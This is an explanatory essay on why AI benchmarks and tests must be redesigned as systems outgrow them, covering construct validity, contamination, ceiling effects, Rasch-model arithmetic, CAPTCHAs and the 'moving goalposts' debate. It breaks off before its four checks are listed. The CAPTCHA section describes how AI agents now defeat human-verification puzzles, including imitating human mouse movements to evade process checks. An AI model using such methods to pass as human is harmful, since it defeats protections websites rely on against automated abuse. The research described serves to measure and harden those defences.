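# Why benchmarks and tests must be redesigned as the capabilities they measure outgrow them

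## What is a benchmark, and how can one be outgrown?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Many of the best-known benchmarks test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on school mathematics, programming or medical knowledge. A program or a person marks the answers, and developers often publish the resulting score when they announce a new model.

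A benchmark that separated good systems from poor ones two years ago may no longer do so, even if the test itself has not changed. Researchers then write a harder or different test, and critics sometimes accuse them of moving the goalposts, meaning that they change the criterion after a machine has met it to avoid conceding what the machine has shown. Whether the accusation is fair depends largely on what went wrong with the old test, and very different faults can look alike from the outside.

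### A hundred questions and three systems

Suppose a teacher writes 100 arithmetic word problems for twelve-year-olds, about train times and shop discounts. Each problem, or *item*, has one number as its answer, and a short program checks a system's answer against the teacher's key. The *score* is the number of correct answers. Three systems take the test, and a weak one scores 3, a mid-level one 55 and a strong one 97.

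The teacher mainly cares about the ability these problems stand in for, which is reasoning through several steps with numbers. That ability is the *construct*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which can be measured directly. Testers have to infer mathematical reasoning from how a system does on a sample of problems. GSM8K, a real benchmark, has almost exactly this design. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, uses GSM8K as its worked example: the designers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, they chose grade-school word problems as the task, and a system earns the point only if its answer matches the key exactly.

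*Construct validity* is the degree to which the score reflects the construct and not something else. Suppose the middling system missed 20 of its 45 problems because of errors in long multiplication. With a calculator, it would score 75, though its reasoning would be no better than before. GSM8K's designers anticipated this problem and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues prefer to change the benchmark itself, for instance by letting a system answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates, so that the score does not depend on whether the system has a calculator.

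Specialists in educational testing call this kind of interference "construct-irrelevant variance". The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education lists this term along with "construct underrepresentation", where a test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. For example, pupils sit the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its setters pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made of AIME questions therefore gives little idea of how well a model handles large numbers, which Bean and colleagues note are difficult for language models.

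Some evidence for a benchmark's construct validity comes from comparing its scores with scores on other tests. If several mathematics benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, systems that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and the scores should correlate less with scores on tests of unrelated abilities. Only 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed presented any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

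A score of 55 also means little without human scores to compare it with. A *human baseline* is the score of a stated group of people on the same items. If twelve-year-olds average 70 and their teachers 99, the middling system scores below the children, and the strong one scores well above them and just below the teachers. Who took the test matters as much as their scores, since "better than humans" could refer to either group. Of the reviewed papers, 32.4% compared their results with a human baseline.

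Now a fourth system, far better at mathematics than the strong one, takes the test and scores 99. It could beat the strong system by three points at most, because the *ceiling* of this test is 100. When scores bunch near the maximum, they no longer show differences in ability, which testers call a ceiling effect. The *floor* hides differences in the same way. Two systems that score 2 and 3 may differ a great deal in how close they come to solving a problem, but the test doesn't measure that. (If the teacher had offered four answers to choose from, guessing would earn about 25, and that would be the floor instead of zero.) An item that every system gets right, or that every system gets wrong, can't distinguish between them. The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, one of the large American testing organisations, uses the word "discrimination" for the power to separate strong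 test-takers from weak ones.

A score of zero can also mislead. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advises engineers in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the usual cause is a broken task, such as one whose instructions never mention a file name the marking program expects.

### Three ways of being outgrown

**The test-takers pass the benchmark's upper limit.** Suppose a school gives the same children the same times-table quiz every September. When they are eight, their marks range from very poor to perfect. By fourteen, nearly all of them get full marks, so the quiz no longer shows who is good at mathematics. The questions are still sound and no one has cheated, but the quiz needs harder questions that test the same ability, just as the teacher with the 100 word problems needs to replace two-step problems with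 six-step ones.

**The thing the test was built to catch or certify becomes harder to catch or certify.** Some shopkeepers check banknotes with a pen whose ink turns dark on ordinary paper. The pen works well against forgers who use a photocopier. Then forgers find paper that does not react, and a note that passes may still be fake. The pen still detects ordinary paper reliably, so a more sensitive pen would not help. The shopkeeper needs to check a different feature of the note, one that present-day forgers cannot copy.

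An AI benchmark can be outgrown when the job it was built to test changes. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre review about 110 critical studies. They cite work showing that several prominent benchmarks date from before language models could chat or learn a task from examples in their instructions. A high score on such a benchmark may still accurately measure performance on the old job. The problem is more severe for safety tests, because the attacks a system must withstand keep changing. The review lists risks that shift with time and context among those that largely static benchmarks can hardly handle.

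**A test score can stop reflecting the ability it is meant to measure.** Suppose a man who needs glasses memorises the optician's chart in the waiting room, then reads the bottom line without a mistake. Smaller letters in the same order would not reveal his poor eyesight. The optician needs a chart with different letters of the same size.

Tests can leak to AI systems without anyone deliberately leaking them, because developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where many tests and their answers are posted. In 2023 the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. As Eriksson and colleagues recount, the model regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later. Memorisation explains that pattern much better than skill does.

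Training for the test can have a similar effect without any leak. When a whole field spends years trying to raise one score, it keeps the methods that happen to suit that test. Bean and colleagues count this as a form of contamination, and they think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. The equivalent for human candidates is coaching, which is short-term teaching meant mainly to raise a test score.

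A system can also take a shortcut, an easier route to the right answer than the one the designers had in mind. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. Most of the collapsed lungs in its training images appeared alongside a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to spot the tube. Eriksson and colleagues report that its performance fell by more than 20% when the images with chest drains were removed. The model had not been given the answers or trained specifically for the test, but it would still have been less reliable for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

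A score can also understate ability. Anthropic describes a customer-service test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the marking scheme counted this as a failure. The fix is again to correct the test item, or at least its scoring rule.

Any of these faults can produce the same score. If the strong system's 97 comes from real ability, harder problems will make the test useful again. If it comes from a leaked answer key, harder problems will seem to help only until they leak too, and researchers will have credited the system with an ability it never had. The teacher can find out by writing 100 new problems of the same difficulty and keeping them private. If the system scores 97 again, it has most likely reached the ceiling through real ability. If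 its score drops to 60, the original items were probably leaked or over-practised. Researchers have run roughly this check on GSM8K. Bean and colleagues note that models did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, and conclude that contamination probably accounts for part of the rise in GSM8K scores over the years. It need not account for the whole rise, since a test can have both a low ceiling and leaked items.

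New problems will not reveal that the system relies on a shortcut if the teacher writes them with the same habits as before. They also will not show that pupils have started using the system differently. If the system scores 97 on both the old and new problems but pupils who use it for homework still get wrong answers, the teacher has to look at what they ask it to do. Perhaps they now photograph whole worksheets and argue with the replies, and the test includes neither.

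### Ranking and certifying

Whether a ceiling matters depends on what the test is for. Norm-referenced tests rank test-takers against one another, while criterion-referenced tests certify that a test-taker meets a fixed standard, however many others meet it. A driving test is criterion-referenced, so every candidate can pass.

The same score can serve either purpose. A psychology manual hosted by Lumen Learning describes a hypothetical study in which 95% of graduate students who scored at least 600 on the verbal part of the GRE, an American admissions exam, go on to pass all their required courses. A university that judges applicants against a fixed standard should admit everyone who scores at least 600. But a department with a dozen places and fifty such applicants has to rank them, so it needs a test on which their scores differ.

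If every system scores between 97 and 99, a test meant to rank them has failed, but a test meant to certify them may correctly show that they all meet the standard. Making a driving test harder because too many people pass would be a mistake, unless the old standard was too low for safety. However, a fixed standard only keeps a test useful when most scores are near the maximum. A driving test can still become outdated when traffic changes, and passing it shows little about driving ability once candidates have memorized the examiner's route.

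Engineers who build AI products keep both sorts of test, and sometimes turn one into the other. Anthropic separates "capability evals" (short for evaluations), which should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement, from "regression evals", which should stay close to 100% so that a drop shows when a change has broken something that used to work. Once a system passes nearly all of a capability eval, the tasks are no longer useful for measuring progress, but they can "graduate" into the regression suite to help detect later failures.

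The main difficulty in certification is deciding where to set the pass mark, or *cut score*. ETS points out that raising it stops more incompetent candidates but also fails more competent ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Consistency also matters. Anthropic calculates that a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. That may be good enough for a tool that drafts code for a programmer to check, but it is poor for one that issues refunds unsupervised.

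### What depends on the scores

Researchers use benchmarks to decide which methods to pursue. A better score is evidence that a new method works, and in much of machine learning it is also the easiest way to get a paper published. Koch and Peterson, two of the critics cited in the review by Eriksson and colleagues, argue that this makes small improvements to proven methods the safest choice and leaves other approaches with too little support. Companies also spend money to get high scores. By one estimate in the same review, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. If the gains came from leaked answers or a shortcut, researchers and companies are putting their effort into the wrong thing.

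Buyers also read benchmark scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says its statistical work on benchmark results is relevant to procurers as well as to developers and evaluators. A hospital that compares two models on a medical test that both have outgrown will see a tie, though the models may differ greatly. It may also find no test for the tasks it needs. Eriksson and colleagues report that when Blagec and colleagues compared what medical practitioners wanted with the available clinical benchmarks, the tasks wanted most urgently had no benchmark.

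Governments have begun to write benchmarks into law. The EU's AI Act uses them to help decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a label that brings extra duties for the developer, and to help set accuracy and security requirements for high-risk systems. Evaluation methods are less settled than the laws. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought public comment on draft guidance until the end of March 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". It has since launched a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This addresses the problem of leaked test items, but doesn't by itself fix benchmarks that are too easy to distinguish the strongest models or that no longer measure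 what evaluators need to know.

The stakes are highest when a score helps decide whether a model is safe to release. A developer may test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and take a low score as reassurance. Once models score high, the test no longer provides that reassurance, but if the test is easy, a high score does not establish that the danger is real. Tests of good behaviour have a different weakness. Ren and colleagues found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a developer could present a model as safer when it is only more capable. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks alone cannot currently provide the assurances policymakers want.

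## Why must a test grow with the ability it measures?

A hospital, a research group or a regulator runs a test to learn something it did not know before, for instance which of two systems is better, or whether a system has some ability at all. The argument that such a test has to change as systems improve goes like this:

1. An item is informative only when there is real doubt about whether the test-taker will get it right.
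2. As a test-taker improves, it gets more of the items right with near certainty, so a fixed set of items leaves less and less in doubt.
3. A pass is evidence of an ability only if test-takers without that ability mostly fail. New test-takers and new methods can break this connection even though the items stay the same.
4. Anyone who wants to go on learning the same thing therefore has to replace the items. Harder items restore the doubt, but a broken connection calls for different ones.

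Specialists in educational testing have a standard model for the part about doubt, which is arithmetic. The part about broken connections depends on what test-takers can do. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, provide more than twenty years of evidence on it.

### How much one answer is worth

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch published the model in 1960. It places test-takers and items on one scale, so that a test-taker has an *ability*, an item has a *difficulty*, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

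P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^-(ability - difficulty))

When a test-taker's ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Ability and difficulty are both measured in *logits*. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one logit above difficulty, and to 95% when it is three logits above.

Statisticians measure how far an answer narrows down the test-taker's ability by its *information*, which is the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of the answer. Write p for the chance of a correct answer. In the Rasch model the slope is p(1-p), and the variance of a right-or-wrong answer is also p(1-p), so the information comes to p(1-p) as well. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. At p = 0.95 it is 0.0475, about a fifth of the peak, and at p = 0.99 it is about a twenty-fifth. The values are the same at the other end, for items that the test-taker gets right 5% or 1% of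 the time. (A strong system's failure on an easy item would be quite revealing, but it happens so seldom that the average answer to such an item is worth very little.)

Suppose two systems take a test of 500 equally difficult items and score 95% and 97%. Each score is partly luck, because another 500 items of the same kind would give a slightly different result. The *standard error* is the typical size of this variation. For a single score it is the square root of p(1-p)/500, where p is the score as a proportion, which gives 0.97 percentage points for the weaker system and 0.76 for the stronger. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.2 points. The two-point lead is about 1.6 standard errors, but researchers usually want about two before they treat a difference as real.

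In logits, the weaker system is 2.94 above the items and the stronger one 3.48, a gap of 0.53. If the same two systems take 500 items that are 3.35 logits harder, the same gap looks very different:

| | Easy items | Harder items |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker system | 95% | 40% |
| Stronger system | 97% | 53% |
| Difference | 2 points | 13 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.2 points | 3.1 points |
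| Difference in standard errors | 1.6 | 4.2 |

Neither system has changed, and the test has no more items than before. With easy items, a tester would need about 3,400 of them to measure a lead of 4.2 standard errors. Making the items too hard is just as bad. On items so hard that the weaker system scores 3%, the stronger one scores 5%, and the lead is back to 1.6 standard errors.

The calculation ignores lucky guesses and assumes that every answer depends on a single ability. It also treats all items as equally difficult, whereas a real benchmark mixes easy and hard ones. A system that scores 95% on a 500-item test might never miss 450 of the items and get the other 50 right half the time, which would in effect make it a 50-item test.

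### Benchmarks as something that wears out

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build this loss into an economic model. In their working paper, a system's score is its true quality plus two kinds of error:

score = quality + bias + noise / B

The bias is any systematic gap between score and quality, such as scores inflated by leaked test items. B is a positive number that Esposito and Zhang call the benchmark's validity, although it mostly reflects discriminative power. As B falls, the noise in the scores grows.

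A benchmark's value, B, is a weighted sum over its items. An item contributes most when its difficulty matches the capability of the best current systems, and less as the gap grows. Leaks and training for the test reduce its contribution further, so an item with an "exposure" of 0.5 counts for half as much as it otherwise would. A benchmark that nobody maintains therefore loses value as the best systems outgrow its items and the items become better known.

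Esposito and Zhang assume the peaked curve instead of deriving it, but the Rasch model supplies one, since p(1-p) has that shape. Their equation fits better once a tester converts raw scores into abilities. In the example above, the standard error of the difference in raw scores fell from 3.1 points to 1.2 near the ceiling, but the gap between the systems shrank even faster. On the logit scale, the standard error of the difference rose from about 0.13 on the harder items to 0.33 on the easy ones.

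The model also covers the cost of keeping a benchmark useful. Only items near the level of the best systems are much use, and harder items need scarcer experts to write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that each further step in difficulty costs more than the last, so the cost of upkeep grows faster than the systems' capability. A company that produces benchmarks receives only part of the benefit they bring to others, so it spends less on them than would be best for society. These conclusions follow directly from the assumptions, and the assumption about cost is the most open to doubt. It is plausible for graduate-level science questions, but much less so for puzzles that a script can generate and make harder by changing a setting.

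### CAPTCHAs and a target that moves

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". @IT's *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか？* (2026) traces the technique to a 2003 paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who defined a CAPTCHA as a test that most people can pass and current programs cannot. Under this definition, a puzzle stops being a CAPTCHA once programs can pass it, even if the puzzle hasn't changed.

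The designer of a mathematics benchmark can keep raising the difficulty, but a CAPTCHA designer can raise it much less, because people still have to pass. In the Rasch model, the more able test-taker has the better chance at any level of difficulty. Once programs read warped letters better than people do, warping the letters further makes the test harder for both and leaves the programs ahead. The designer then has to find another skill at which people are still better.

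As attackers improved their character recognition, defenders added noise to distorted-text CAPTCHAs, and people struggled to read the result. By 2014 automated tools had passed 99% accuracy on them. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles and compared their results with the best published attacks. People read distorted text correctly 50% to 84% of the time, depending on the version, while the best program did so 99.8% of the time. On hCAPTCHA's image puzzles, people scored 71% to 81% and a program scored 98%. On Google's reCAPTCHA images, people scored 81% and a program scored 85%.

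These comparisons are rough. The machine figures come from other researchers' earlier papers, which used different puzzles. Searles and colleagues had no answer key for the text puzzles, so they counted agreement between participants who saw the same image. That agreement rises to between 73% and 93% if capitalization is ignored. People still score lower than machines on text, but the four-point gap on reCAPTCHA images is too small to support a conclusion.

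Harder puzzles also drive people away. In a follow-up experiment, 174 of the 574 participants gave up before the end, even though Searles and colleagues were paying them. In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) studied how more than 3,600 users of a university's account system dealt with reCAPTCHA over 13 months, and concluded that websites should stop using this type of check.

Designers moved on to puzzles that combine seeing, planning and using a web page. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 kinds, such as dragging jigsaw pieces into place or clicking icons in a given order. It leaves out distorted text and plain image selection because simple programs already solved both. In May 2025, people solved 93.3% of the puzzles, while the best AI agent, a language model that operates a web browser by itself, solved 40.0%.

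Nine months later, some of the same researchers reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved one animal-selection puzzle every time and a "Bingo" puzzle 80% to 90% of the time. An agent can solve Bingo, which had looked like a test of reasoning, by taking a screenshot, writing the grid down as a table, looking for a swap that completes a row, and clicking twice, and it can check each step as it goes. So instead of making Bingo harder, the researchers designed 27 new kinds of puzzle around other tasks that agents do badly, such as following movement over time or dragging an object to a precise spot. People solved 98.8% of these, taking 31 seconds on average. The best agent, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%, in a run that cost about $3,122.

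Part of that gap comes from how Liu and colleagues picked the puzzles. They kept a new kind only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of a trial batch and people solved more than 90%. But models from other companies did about as badly as Gemini, so the puzzles exploit more than one model's quirks. It's unclear how long the gap will last. On one jigsaw puzzle, the agent pressed Submit without dragging a single piece, which looks like a mistake developers could train away.

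A CAPTCHA only works if the website limits retries, and how low a machine's pass rate must stay depends on that limit. *COGNITION* (2025), a study of language models as CAPTCHA solvers, uses 40% on a single attempt as its working threshold, while Liu and colleagues want a rate close to zero. If attempts are independent, a program that passes 40% of the time has about a 92% chance of getting through within five attempts. Even a program with a 5.9% pass rate has a slightly better than even chance within twelve attempts.

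By June 2026 agents had improved again on the more established designs. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten kinds of puzzle, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0%. It scored 98% on aligning sliders and jigsaw pieces. Six months earlier, *COGNITION* had listed precise positioning among the hard tasks, though it used different puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 did worst at clicking icons in the right order, scoring 55.5%. On harder versions of five of the puzzles, its average fell to 62.0%.

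Song and colleagues then counted a correct answer only if the page's record of clicks and drags fitted a genuine solution. On the eight kinds of puzzle that allow this check, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 45.0%. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), people and agents did equally well on two kinds of image puzzle (the difference was well within chance), but they could still be told apart by the order in which they clicked the tiles. Checking how an answer was reached may not work for long either, since recent demonstrations have shown agents imitating human mouse movements quite convincingly.

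As of autumn 2026, AI agents can solve many familiar CAPTCHAs, but a very strong system can still get stuck on a simple one. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) relays an account of a transcript that Anthropic published in September. A Claude model so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it had to pick the shape that did not match the others, and it kept reconsidering its choice until the puzzle expired. A single transcript can't establish a failure rate, but it is a reason not to assume that general capability carries over to every small task.

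Meanwhile, some services are looking for evidence other than puzzles. CommentCaMarche's *Ces nouveaux CAPTCHA de Google sont conçus pour résister aux IA* reports that Google has been trialling one such check since April 2026. A visitor who looks suspicious scans a QR code, and their phone confirms to Google's or Apple's servers that it is a genuine device. This shuts out some users. According to @IT, Browserbase, a company promoting a scheme for AI agents to prove their identity to websites, argues that developers will sooner or later automate any task that has a right answer, and that websites should check whether a visitor is trustworthy instead of whether it is human.

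The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but an older problem gives us reason to take it seriously. Spammers have long paid people to solve CAPTCHAs. The test correctly detects a human, but the website still gets the spam.

### Could a test have enough room from the start?

One alternative to repeatedly redesigning tests is to build one that nobody can outgrow. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a survey of proposed tests, lists two properties related to this goal among those of a good test. The test should have a "wide range", from low intelligence up to superintelligence. It should also be "fundamental", meaning that changes in technology and knowledge should not require revising it.

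Legg and Hutter's own proposal is *universal intelligence*, a weighted sum of the total rewards an agent can expect to earn in every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment whose shortest possible description is K bits long gets a weight of 2^-K, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The definition doesn't depend on any particular technology or body of human knowledge. But no program can work out K in general, and Legg and Hutter consider universal intelligence more a definition than a test. A usable version would need a substitute for K and a sample of environments. Even the ideal version might not separate strong agents well. If they all master the simple environments, they can differ only in the complex ones, where the weights are tiny, so their scores would bunch together too.

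An ordinary test can avoid saturation by covering a wide range of difficulty, but it then measures imprecisely throughout that range. Suppose a tester spreads the 500 items evenly over 20 logits, about six times the step from the easy test to the harder one in the example. The test then provides a total information of about 25 for any system well inside that range, compared with 125 if all 500 items matched the system's ability. The wide test is therefore about as imprecise as the nearly saturated easy test, which gave the 95% system about 24.

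*Adaptive testing* avoids most of this waste. A computer starts with a medium-difficulty item, then gives a harder one after a correct answer and an easier one after a mistake. It updates its estimate of the test-taker's ability after each answer and picks the next item close to that estimate, so the chance of a correct answer is near 50%. If the item bank holds enough suitable items, 100 well-chosen ones give as much information as all 500 in the wide test.

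But an adaptive test's item bank still has a hardest item. When a system improves beyond it, the computer can only keep serving the hardest items it has, and the test saturates like any other. Someone then has to write harder items and estimate their difficulty, which is awkward while no test-taker can solve them. The adaptive test is still an improvement because it turns redesign into regular maintenance, possibly on one continuous scale.

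Generating items by formula comes closer to removing the need for redesign. Legg and Hutter describe the C-Test, a set of sequence puzzles like those in IQ tests, whose designers calculate the complexity of each puzzle mathematically and could in principle keep generating more complex ones. But a high score may not show general ability. Legg and Hutter observe that a computer could get a respectable IQ score with special-purpose algorithms for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies, and be next to useless at anything else. More complex sequences would not necessarily reveal this. The new CAPTCHAs have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues can generate puzzles of most of their 27 kinds practically without limit, but an agent that learns the trick behind one kind can keep solving new examples of it.

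Competition is another way to avoid a ceiling. Masum and colleagues, whose proposal Legg and Hutter review, would compare AI systems in pairs and rate them much as chess players are rated, so that the opposition gets stronger as the systems improve. This shows which system is better, but they admit that it leaves open which tasks are worth competing at. A rating against other systems also does not establish that even the winner is good enough for a particular job.

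### When everyone is allowed to pass

The same arithmetic shows why a certification test, such as the driving test, can stay the same when nearly everyone passes. Suppose the pass mark on the easy 500-item test is 80%. The system that scored 95% is 15 points above it, with a standard error of about one point. Although the test could barely separate 95% from 97%, it leaves no reasonable doubt that both systems meet the standard. The argument for redesign therefore applies only while the tester's question is still unanswered.

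The standard itself can become inadequate, though. Suppose a company requires an AI system to get 99% of steps right, and an employee checks every step. Later the company lets the system carry out 100-step jobs unsupervised. If errors are independent, it will finish only about 37% of those jobs without a mistake. Neither the system nor the test has changed, but 99% is no longer enough, so the company has a reason to raise the standard regardless of which systems pass.

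CAPTCHAs also have a fixed standard. Visitors either pass or fail, and designers have never wanted to rank those who pass. They still had to redesign the puzzles because a correct answer stopped being evidence that a person had given it. Similarly, a test for dangerous capabilities stops being reassuring once systems pass it.

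## When is a harder test a moved goalpost?

Replacing a CAPTCHA that programs can solve is uncontroversial because the website still needs protection that the old puzzle no longer provides. Tests of intelligence are more contentious because people use them to argue about whether machines can think, and some of them strongly want the answer to be no.

### The accusation

Chess is the usual example. For decades people treated playing it well as a sign of thought. Then in 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and critics replied that it had won by brute force, without understanding the game. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, chess suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence. Machines later became good at translation and conversation, and few people took that as proof of intelligence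 either. The article begins with a friend's argument that most people in 1995 would have called the intelligence of today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman.

This pattern is known as the *AI effect*. Tesler's theorem sums it up by defining AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. The AI historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* (2004) that once a machine solves a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence, which leaves AI researchers with only the problems they haven't solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that people call a system "just computation" as soon as they understand it.

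The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suspects that when machines acquire an ability, people downgrade it to something mechanical so that humans stay special. If he's right, we learn nothing about machines from the critics' verdict. Someone who withdraws credit after every success will conclude "not intelligent" whatever the machines do, and so has no reason to run a test.

Moving the goalposts is a serious charge. It applies to individuals, but the people who make it often talk about what "we" do. If one philosopher said in 1970 that chess requires thought and another said in 2000 that conversation does, neither has changed position. To support the charge, an accuser has to show that the same person held one standard before the result and a harder one after it.

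### A pass is evidence

The main defence of making a test harder after it has been passed is that passing was only evidence of an ability. Most of the debate is about the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person.

The philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 that a machine's success at the imitation game would be inductive evidence that it thinks. His reasoning, as Kaas (2023) sets it out in *Transcendence*, is that we infer from other people's behavior that they think, so it would be odd to demand more from machines. But new evidence can overturn an inductive conclusion. If a machine passed and the testers then discovered that a person was operating it by remote control, an example of Moor's quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing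 Test*, they would be right to withdraw their verdict.

Moor accepts that facts about a machine's inner workings can overturn a favourable verdict, but he rejects the claim that testers must know those workings before they can reach one. Deep Blue's critics were entitled to use what they knew about how it won, provided there was some kind of success they would have accepted as evidence.

The philosopher Ned Block went further with an imaginary creature, now called Blockhead, that stores a response to everything that could happen to it in its life. It behaves exactly like a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, no amount of intelligent-seeming behaviour can guarantee intelligence. However, nobody could build Blockhead. The computer scientist Drew McDermott calculated that a table of responses covering just 50 conversational exchanges would need about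 10^22278 entries. That rules out storing every response as a way to pass without intelligence, though there may be more practical ways.

When someone discovers a shortcut to passing a test, a pass should count as weaker evidence of the ability being tested. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine has some general ability. She expects 80% of machines with the ability to pass her test, and 1% of machines without it. If the machine passes, she should raise her estimate to about 90%. If she then learns of a narrow trick that would let 40% of machines without the ability pass, she should lower her estimate to about 18%. She is still trying to find out whether the machine has the general ability, but she now knows that her test is a poor way to do so.

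The revision also weakens the sceptics' evidence from failed tests. Under her old assumptions, a failure would have reduced the odds that a machine had the ability by about four-fifths. Under the new ones, it reduces them by only two-thirds. In the extreme case, where machines with and without the ability are equally likely to pass, neither a pass nor a failure is evidence about the ability. So a critic who says that a pass shows nothing can't also cite years of failures as proof that machines lack intelligence.

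In *Look who's moving the goal posts now*, the philosopher Larry Hauser (2001) considered Turing's prediction that computers would do well at the imitation game by about 2000. They had failed badly, and Hauser took this to confirm that the game was an apt test of human-level intelligence and, in particular, that it wasn't too easy. Anyone who accepts his reasoning has to give some weight to a later pass. But the programs of the time broke down under simple questioning, so their failures couldn't show that a fluent program lacking some other part of intelligence would fail too.

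### Criteria nobody had spelled out

Sometimes a person seems to change their criterion when they had never fully stated it. Suppose a woman buying a used car asks whether it runs, and the seller starts the engine. She asks whether it runs at motorway speed, and he takes her for a drive. Then she asks whether it starts when it's freezing outside. She has wanted to know all along whether the car will get her to work through the winter, though the seller may feel that she'll never be satisfied. Her first question was a poor substitute for that one, and she may not have realized it until he answered.

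Questions about general intelligence are especially prone to this, since nobody has a complete list of what makes up human flexibility. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on when such revisions are fair, gives an example from a seminar on friendship with chatbots. One student had friends they knew only through text, so an AI friend seemed much the same. Thinking it over, the student realised that they and these friends assumed they would meet if one of them travelled near the other. The student had relied on that assumption without noticing it until there were chatbots that couldn't satisfy it.

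The seller in the example can protect himself by asking the buyer what would settle the matter. If she can answer, they have a test. If she can't, she may still be asking in good faith, but he can't distinguish her from someone who has already decided not to buy.

### Barring monsters

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples, and his favourite case was a formula about solids with flat faces. According to the formula, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 - 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, so the result is 4.

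One way to save the formula is to define "solid" so that the hollow cube doesn't count. Lakatos called this *monster-barring*. It protects the formula, but nobody learns why the hollow cube broke it, and the next awkward shape will need another exclusion. A better response is to go back to the proof, which removes one face and flattens the rest of the surface into a single sheet. This step fails for the hollow cube because its surface comes in two separate pieces. The mathematician can then make the hidden assumption explicit by restricting the formula to solids whose surface can be flattened in this way. This condition also excludes shapes that nobody had brought up, such as a picture frame.

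Suppose a critic claims that no machine can do anything that requires intelligence. When a machine wins at chess, the critic says that chess doesn't require intelligence, and later says the same about Go and translation. The critic ends up with Tesler's theorem, the claim that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. No machine can ever refute that claim. A more useful response is to identify the assumption that Deep Blue's victory disproved, namely that a player needs general reasoning to win at chess. A machine can search through moves instead, because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner. If that explanation is right, specialised machines should also master other games of this kind and still be unable to do much else, and that is what happened. AlphaGo beat the best Go players between 2015 and 2017. The later program AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi, and Kaas notes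 that it couldn't pass the Turing test, though he also thinks it plays intelligently.

Lakatos similarly called a research programme *progressive* if its revisions lead to new predictions and *degenerating* if they only accommodate results that contradict it. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe kept adding small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' paths to fit observations already made, but the circles didn't predict anything new. When later astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory gave it, they worked out where an unseen planet would have to be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. *Summits and Goalposts* applies Lakatos's distinction to AI. By this standard, a critic may replace a beaten test if the new one comes with an account of what the ability is and a prediction that could turn out wrong.

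But the prediction has to be risky. Liu and colleagues kept a new kind of CAPTCHA only if the model Gemini 3 Flash mostly failed it, so the model's failures on the finished set were no surprise. That is fine for a CAPTCHA, but a critic who picks tasks this way and then announces that machines can't do them hasn't predicted anything. It would be riskier to predict that machines that pass the new test will also do some other work that current machines can't.

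### Four checks

These arguments suggest four questions to ask anyone who replaces a test after a machine has passed it.

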